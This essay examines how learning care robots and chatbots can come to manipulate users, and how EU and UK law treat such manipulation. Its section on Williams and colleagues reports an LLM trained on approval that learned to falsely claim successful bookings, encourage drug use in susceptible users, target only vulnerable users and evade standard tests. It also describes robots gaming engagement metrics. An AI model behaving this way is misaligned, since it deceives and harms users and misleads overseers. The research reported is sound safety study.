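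In the standard model of a learning system, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ (theta), for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can also change θ, and the same event can score differently depending on θ. Somebody therefore has to choose which value of θ the system should use to score events.

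Suppose Marie's robot presses her to walk every morning. She hates being pressed, so she rates each of the first two days at −2. By the end of the second day, the robot has changed her attitude, and she rates each later day of pressing at +1. A day without pressing always scores 0. The table shows the total for a two-day and a ten-day programme, where R is the rating of day *t*.

| Preferences used | Formula | Two days | Ten days |
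|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Sum of R(θ at the start, day *t*) | −4 | −20 |
| Current | Sum of R(θ on day *t*, day *t*) | −4 | +4 |
| Final | Sum of R(θ at the end, day *t*) | +2 | +10 |

If the robot is scored by Marie's initial preferences, it must not press her, even if she would become happy with being pressed. This protects her from a robot that wears her down, but it also stops her from changing her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot keeps scoring itself by his initial preferences, it will encourage those ways of thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

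Serving a user's initial preferences doesn't always prevent an assistant from influencing the user, either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

Scoring each day by Marie's preferences at the time lets the robot pressure her if the programme lasts more than six days, because her later approval makes up for her early objections. This scoring method gives the robot a reason to turn her into someone who is easier to satisfy, even though it may seem fair to let her rate each day as she lives it.

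Scoring the robot by the user's final preferences permits the most influence. It justifies even the two-day programme, which Marie hated from beginning to end, because she approves of it afterwards. The robot gets full credit for approval that it produced itself. Carroll and colleagues think common methods of training chatbots resemble this kind of scoring, because people judge a chatbot's answers after reading them, and an answer can influence the person judging it.

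We cannot tell from the numbers which scoring is right, because they would fit both a robot that broke Marie's resistance and one that helped her discover that walking is pleasant once the stiffness wears off. Carroll and colleagues accept that different stories with the same mathematical structure can call for different moral judgements. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would have to find out how Marie's attitude changed, as Christman's account requires.

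They compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either allows objectionable influence or is so cautious that the system may have to do nothing. Their most careful proposal lets the system act only if the person would rate its conduct at least as highly as doing nothing, whatever state of mind they could end up in. This rules out pressing Marie, because she would initially score ten days of it at −20, compared with 0 for doing nothing. It would allow a reminder that she found slightly useful both beforehand and afterwards.

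For a user who depends on a robot, however, "doing nothing" is a poor standard of comparison. If Emma's robot did nothing, she would go without supper, so she might prefer almost any treatment that included supper. A robot that fed her only when she said please could pass the test. The robot's treatment of her should instead be compared with the help she is owed, which is the moral baseline from the debate about coercion.

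Another idea is to make the robot short-sighted by scoring it over a few days at most. If the score is based on Marie's current preferences, pressing her would no longer raise it. But a sad face that gets her to drink within the hour would still raise the score, and the robot would ignore any damage to her trust over the following months. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with misleading headlines, which attract clicks today and make readers more suspicious later. A system scored over a longer period would have avoided them.

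The examples are deliberately simple and use no data from real users. They also assume that the system knows exactly what people prefer and how its actions will change them. Real robots would have to estimate both, so the designers of those robots would face the same moral choice with worse information.

### Chatbots trained to win approval

The clearest experimental evidence that a system can learn to manipulate comes from chatbots, not robots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from users simulated by other language models. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training and at first almost always behaved acceptably.

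Within a few rounds of training, the system had learned harmful ways of getting approval. In a therapy-style conversation, it encouraged a user who wanted to take drugs to do so. When it failed to book a ticket, it told the user that it had succeeded, or tried to talk her out of the trip.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. The background text for these users suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the other users could make up their own minds. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the susceptible users and behaved properly with everyone else. It could single them out even when the text did not call them gullible.

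This behaviour would be hard to detect in care. If a supplier had 1,000 robots in people's homes and they manipulated 20 of the users, a check of 30 homes chosen at random would miss all 20 more than half the time. In the experiment, standard tests for flattery and offensive language also failed to detect it. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original.

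Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often helped more. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

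Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and was often willing to deceive people, supposedly for their own good. This looks like paternalism, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. The model may instead have learned to produce a respectable reason for whatever earned approval. Either way, a robot's explanation that it acted for Marie's benefit would be weak evidence that it did.

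No real users took part in these experiments, and the models were small even for 2024. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make learned manipulation more effective, but they did not test this on larger systems. Their results show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they do not measure how often this happens in products people use.

A robot that runs on a language model could face the same incentive if its supplier trained it on users' smiles, thanks or ratings. Researchers have begun to study how such machines persuade people. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) offers a framework for experiments, and *Never say never* (2026) examines how the knowledge available to an agent affects its persuasiveness in conversations meant to motivate physiotherapy patients. But a robot can be persuasive without having learned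 to manipulate. To find out whether training on approval teaches robots to manipulate people at home, researchers would need to follow the same users as the robot learned, and look separately at those who were lonely or especially dependent on it.

### Therapy that is too comfortable

A robot that learns to please its user can also ask too little of her. Andriella and colleagues warn that a therapy or rehabilitation robot may stick to methods its user finds comfortable, because they keep her engaged, and avoid harder ones that she needs. They base this warning on an analysis of the risks, not an experiment.

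Suppose a stroke patient finishes 95% of her sessions when the exercises are easy and 70% when they are hard, but a hard session does twice as much for her arm. A robot scored on finished sessions will choose the easy exercises. If we count the benefit of an easy session as 1, she gets an average of 0.95 per planned session, instead of the 1.40 she would get with hard exercises. She may still be very satisfied with the robot, and its supplier may still report excellent engagement.

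Personalisation can make this harder to correct. A robot that has underestimated the patient will give her easy tasks, so it will never see her manage a difficult one, and its predictions about her will look accurate. Andriella and colleagues point out that scoring well on the robot's own measures can be a sign of the problem, since a robot that minimises a user's effort will often score well on engagement and efficiency. They recommend measuring whether the user keeps her skills and her confidence in her abilities over time. Otherwise, a loss of either might not become obvious until the supplier takes the robot away.

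An easy exercise programme respects the patient's choice if she knows that harder exercises would help more and still prefers the easy ones. If the robot drops the harder exercises without telling her, she cannot make that choice. Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's goals instead of the users' considered interests. By this definition, a robot that used the patient's liking for comfort to improve its engagement figures could be manipulating her, even if she enjoyed every session.

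The supplier could score the robot on recovery instead, but this would bring back the risk of it learning to press the patient too hard. She and her therapist would have to agree on how much discomfort to accept, and the robot could then look for the most useful exercises within that limit.

### Consent to methods the robot has not learned yet

Learning also makes it harder to rely on advance consent. Draper and Sorell require a patient to agree to both the ends and the means of her rehabilitation, but a learning robot may discover which means work only after she has agreed. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish between hiding the aim of an influence and hiding how it works. People may know that a social media site aims to keep them watching without knowing how it does so. Similarly, Marie may know that her robot is there to get her to exercise, but she and even its designers may not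 know that it has begun to delay her breakfast to achieve this.

Telling her about the robot's methods once, when it arrives, would therefore not be enough. It would be better to agree with her on a list of permitted actions and let the robot learn only within that list. It could learn whether she prefers a reminder at nine or at ten and which wording she finds clearest, with a limit on the number of reminders so that it doesn't learn to nag. It could not add refusals to the list, even if it found that they worked.

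Designers would still have to monitor actions that the robot needs for other purposes, such as charging its battery. If it delayed 80% of Marie's requests by going to charge before she had exercised, but only 10% afterwards, with the battery equally full, it would be withholding help, even if the designers had labelled the action "charging".

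## Where the law draws the line

If Marie's robot learns to delay her breakfast until she exercises, its supplier could in principle be breaking the law, even though nobody planned the delay. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans certain manipulative and exploitative AI systems. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban can cover manipulative techniques that a system has learned, for example by gaming the human feedback used to train it.

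The supplier probably does not violate the ban if the delay does Marie no serious harm, because the ban applies only where significant harm is likely. Most of the moral objections to such a robot, however, concern her right to decide for herself.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act is about technique. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
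2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) can apply whether or not a system uses a prohibited technique, but the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It must also materially distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, but it does not have to impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's reason is that such vulnerabilities already reduce this ability. That reasoning comes close to stereotyping older people as incompetent,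 though omitting the requirement helps users like Nina, who knows exactly what her robot is doing.

The Act places duties on providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. If Nina's daughter sets up the robot privately, she has no duties as a deployer, but a care agency that chose the same rule would have them. The provider has duties in both cases, and the Commission expects it to build in safeguards against misuse it could reasonably foresee.

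Very simple software may fall outside the Act. In *Reaching the last mile*, an analysis of the EU rules for a chatbot that supports stroke survivors, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) explain that a system that only follows fixed if-then rules does not count as AI under the Act. A robot whose face droops four hours after Marie's last drink might be that simple, but one that learns from her reactions is not.

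Assuming that the Act applies, the three cases come out roughly as follows:

| Condition | Invented statistic | Nina's tea | Marie's drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique (a) | Yes, deception | Only if she cannot resist | Only if she cannot resist or the robot hides the rule |
| Impaired informed decision (a) | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not, if the rule is open |
| Exploits age or disability (b) | Only if it targets such a weakness | Possibly | Probably |
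| Material distortion of behaviour (both) | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Significant harm (both) | Unlikely if the exercises are safe | Unlikely if only tea is at stake | Unlikely if she has enough to drink and can walk safely |

### The invented statistic

The claim that 90% of patients never skip their exercises is deceptive, because the designers made it up to influence Marie. It is less clear that the claim appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options and their risks and benefits. Marie still knows that walking hurts and that it helps her leg, so the supplier could argue that a false claim about other patients makes little difference. That argument would be weaker if the figure convinced her that her pain was normal and that she should ignore it.

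Significant harm is the condition least likely to be met. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission does not regard this as prohibited, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term health benefits outweigh it. Marie's supplier could make the same argument about getting her to walk.

In another example, a well-being chatbot leads some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if a heart attack is a foreseeable result, even if the provider intended no harm. So the same invented statistic could be lawful if it gets Marie to take a gentle walk but unlawful if it gets her to do exercises likely to cause a bad fall.

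The smoking example is uncomfortably close to the argument that a user's long-term interests justify overruling her. The Commission weighs the smoker's discomfort against his future health, but gives no weight to his not having chosen the method. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits, which is a strange reassurance because subliminal techniques are hidden by definition.

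### Nina's tea and Marie's drinks

Nina's robot hides nothing from her and tells her nothing false. Its refusal might still count as purposefully manipulative, because *Recital 29* in the Act's preamble extends the ban to techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". But Nina understands her options and can refuse to give in, and perhaps make her own tea, so Article 5(1)(a) is unlikely to apply.

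Article 5(1)(b) fits Nina's case better. The Commission counts physical as well as cognitive weaknesses as vulnerabilities, so a rule that works because she needs help after her stroke might exploit a disability. The guidelines give the example of a robot meant to assist older people that exploits their vulnerable situation and forces them into activities against their free choice, which can cause serious psychological harm.

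A few missed cups of tea would hardly cause harm of that kind, but months of humiliation might, because the Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time. It also accepts that harm less significant for most people may be significant for someone old or disabled. If the robot refused to help Nina to the toilet, serious harm would be much easier to show.

The Commission also requires the distorted behaviour itself to cause the harm. Saying "please" does not injure Nina, but if she refuses to say it and becomes dehydrated, the robot has harmed her without getting her to do what its owner wanted. It is unclear whether the ban covers this.

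Rationing Marie's drinks relies on her finding it hard to fetch them. If she always has enough within reach and can walk safely, significant harm is unlikely. If the supplier or a care agency could foresee that she would fall on the way to the kitchen, the ban might well apply. The Commission treats bruises and temporary discomfort as minor, but would separately consider how they affect a vulnerable person.

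### Wrongs below the harm threshold

The Commission says these bans are meant to protect people's autonomy and well-being, but the main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Losing control over a decision does not count as a significant harm unless it leads to one of these. The invented statistic can therefore be lawful even though it wrongs Marie by lying to her about her treatment.

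There are good reasons for a threshold. The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations of them interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Few people would want a regulator with such powers to investigate every robot that expresses disappointment to influence its user. These are reasons to limit what regulators punish, but they don't give designers permission to mislead users in small ways.

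EU consumer law covers some of the gap, because it bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm. It could apply if the invented statistic persuaded Marie to renew her subscription, but probably not if it only persuaded her to exercise, because that is not a commercial decision.

### Treatment, rehabilitation and consent

Recital 29 exempts practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation, if they comply with the applicable law and medical standards, for example by having the explicit consent of the patient or her legal representative. The European Commission treats this consent as a condition for using subliminal techniques in treatment.

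Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The exemption also matters only where the ban would otherwise apply, so it is irrelevant to a harmless reminder but might be needed for a painful course of rehabilitation.

This exemption would protect fewer robots than Draper and Sorell's comparison between a care robot and a physiotherapist might suggest. A walking programme that Marie's nurse recommends for her ulcers plausibly counts as treatment. Rationing her drinks to enforce it is harder to defend, because somebody would have to show that the rationing meets medical standards. Marie would also have to agree explicitly to the rationing, not just to being reminded.

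Practising courtesy is not physical rehabilitation. If the stroke has changed Nina's temper, a psychologist might include courtesy practice in a treatment plan, with Nina's consent, but her daughter's wish for a more polite mother does not make it treatment. The recital does not cover withdrawal of consent. Patients with capacity can generally stop a treatment they once accepted, so it is very doubtful that the exemption would still apply once Nina demanded that someone remove the rule.

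Consent can matter outside medicine too. The Commission accepts a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language, provided that it operates transparently and the user freely chooses it. On this reasoning, Marie could agree to be influenced in ways she would not notice at the time, but her family could not agree for her just because they had bought the robot.

### Guidance and enforcement since 2025

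The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as highly fragmented. No authority appears to have applied the ban to an assistive robot, so its effect on cases like Nina's is untested.

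The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments add two prohibitions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that these concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so they do not affect the cases here. It also reports that the Omnibus postpones the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

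That delay could matter for care robots. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that software for a medical purpose may count as a medical device, and that devices in class IIa or above are automatically high-risk AI. Their providers' duties include managing risks and ensuring human oversight. A chatbot's advice to take a daily walk is usually wellness advice when given to the public, but it may be therapeutic when given to stroke survivors to help them recover movement. If a robot prompts Marie to walk so that her ulcers heal, that could be therapeutic too.

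### Six principles for a chatbot

Marsfeldt and colleagues propose six principles for separating acceptable nudges from manipulation. A nudge should leave the user a choice, explain its purpose, make no false claims, present benefits and risks realistically, avoid exploiting emotions such as fear or guilt, and support goals the user has set. They illustrate each principle with an example of a nudge and an example of manipulation.

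Under the truthfulness requirement, the chatbot may tell a patient that answering today's questionnaire will help track her recovery, but not that "90% of patients like you never skip their exercise", which is almost exactly what Marie's robot claims. Under the requirement to respect a patient's vulnerabilities, it may suggest a shorter set of exercises if she is tired, but it may not tell her, "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family."

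Marsfeldt and colleagues treat their manipulative examples as excluded under the AI Act. This overstates the law, because the Act also requires that significant harm be likely, as they acknowledge elsewhere. Their principles are more useful as ethical advice. Researchers in human-computer interaction developed the analysis and had four legal scholars review it, but did not test the examples on patients. The researchers warn against treating the paper as a blueprint for compliance.

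The advice applies well to what a robot says, and it gives a reason to object to the sad face, which can exploit guilt without words. But a patient can close a chatbot and still get her dinner, while someone who relies on a robot for meals may not be able to turn it away so easily. A robot could follow all six principles in its speech and still pressure its user through its actions.

Suppose Marie's robot asks whether she would like to walk now or later, and she chooses later. If it then refuses to fetch her a drink until she has walked, she never really had the choice it offered. For a robot, the first principle would have to guarantee that a user who declines a suggestion still gets all the help she is owed. The last principle needs the same guarantee, because Marie can set herself a goal of walking every day without agreeing to be refused a drink when she misses it.

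### Unwise decisions and less restrictive options

Capacity law deals directly with who may decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity and bars anyone from treating a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise.

Louis's relatives therefore cannot use his poker or his unreported falls as proof that he lacks capacity. They would have to show that an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. If he can do these things, the Act gives them no authority to decide for him. A lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which appoints someone to make such decisions, would take effect only when he lacks the capacity to make them himself.

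If Louis did lack capacity, any decision made for him would have to be in his best interests and take account of his wishes, feelings and values. The decision-maker should normally consult his family, but being next of kin does not give anyone the final say. The decision-maker must also consider whether an option that restricts Louis's rights and freedom less would work as well. For example, the robot could ask Louis whether he is all right and call for help only if he does not answer.

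The same requirement would apply if Marie developed dementia and her relatives wanted the robot to ration her drinks. They would first have to consider a handrail, a chair on the way to the kitchen or a robot that walks beside her. However, the Act does not always require the gentlest method. Rationing might still be lawful if it was in her best interests overall and the alternatives would work less well.

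The Act offers less protection against a robot that refuses to help. In practice, much of what it does is protect carers from legal liability when they do things that would normally need consent, such as washing or lifting someone. Using a robot to hold Louis in his chair would need a justification of this kind, but having it refuse to make Nina's tea usually would not, because her daughter generally has no legal duty to provide a robot that makes tea. Nina's daughter may therefore be free to set the rule even if she has no authority over Nina. In extreme cases, relatives might commit the English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour in a family relationship, but this requires repeated or continuous conduct with a serious effect on the victim.

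### Will and preferences

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. States must give them access to the support they need to exercise it, and must provide safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences" and protect them from conflicts of interest and undue influence. The convention binds states, so its effect on a robot that relatives set up depends largely on national law.

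The safeguards suggest that Louis's heirs should not control the robot's gambling settings, because they stand to gain from what he does not spend. They also suggest that if Marie agrees to walk only because the robot is withholding her drink, her carers should not treat her agreement as an expression of her will.

The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets Article 12 more strictly than many states do. Its first general comment (2014) rejected decisions based on a person's objective best interests. If nobody can establish what the person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee asks for a decision based on the best interpretation of their will and preferences. If Marie had always preferred comfort to quick healing, this would count strongly against rationing. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a decision-maker would have to consider her preference but could still conclude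 that her health mattered more.

A person's will and preferences may also conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed in 2019 that a person's will consists of her deeper, lasting commitments, while her preferences are what she wants at the moment. On this view, if Emma has resolved to stop drinking but asks for whisky tonight, her preference conflicts with her will. The convention defines neither term, so it does not settle whether the robot should pour the drink.

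### A standard for ethical nudging

Technical standards could give designers more detailed guidance than these laws do. In 2017, the engineering association IEEE began work on P7008, a standard for "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other autonomous systems. The standard was meant to describe typical nudges and set out methods for designing them ethically. By the end of 2024, IEEE had published several standards from the same series, including one on systems that imitate empathy, but it had not published P7008.

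The IEEE project's description defines nudges as open or hidden suggestions or manipulations meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than Thaler and Sunstein's definition, which requires a nudge to be easy to avoid. Marie's reminder, the sad face and the invented statistic are all nudges under the IEEE definition, so a designer cannot use the label to tell which of them is acceptable.

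Such a standard would normally be voluntary. A care agency could make it binding by writing it into the purchase contract for the robots, and could also require that users be able to turn off any nudge without losing help.
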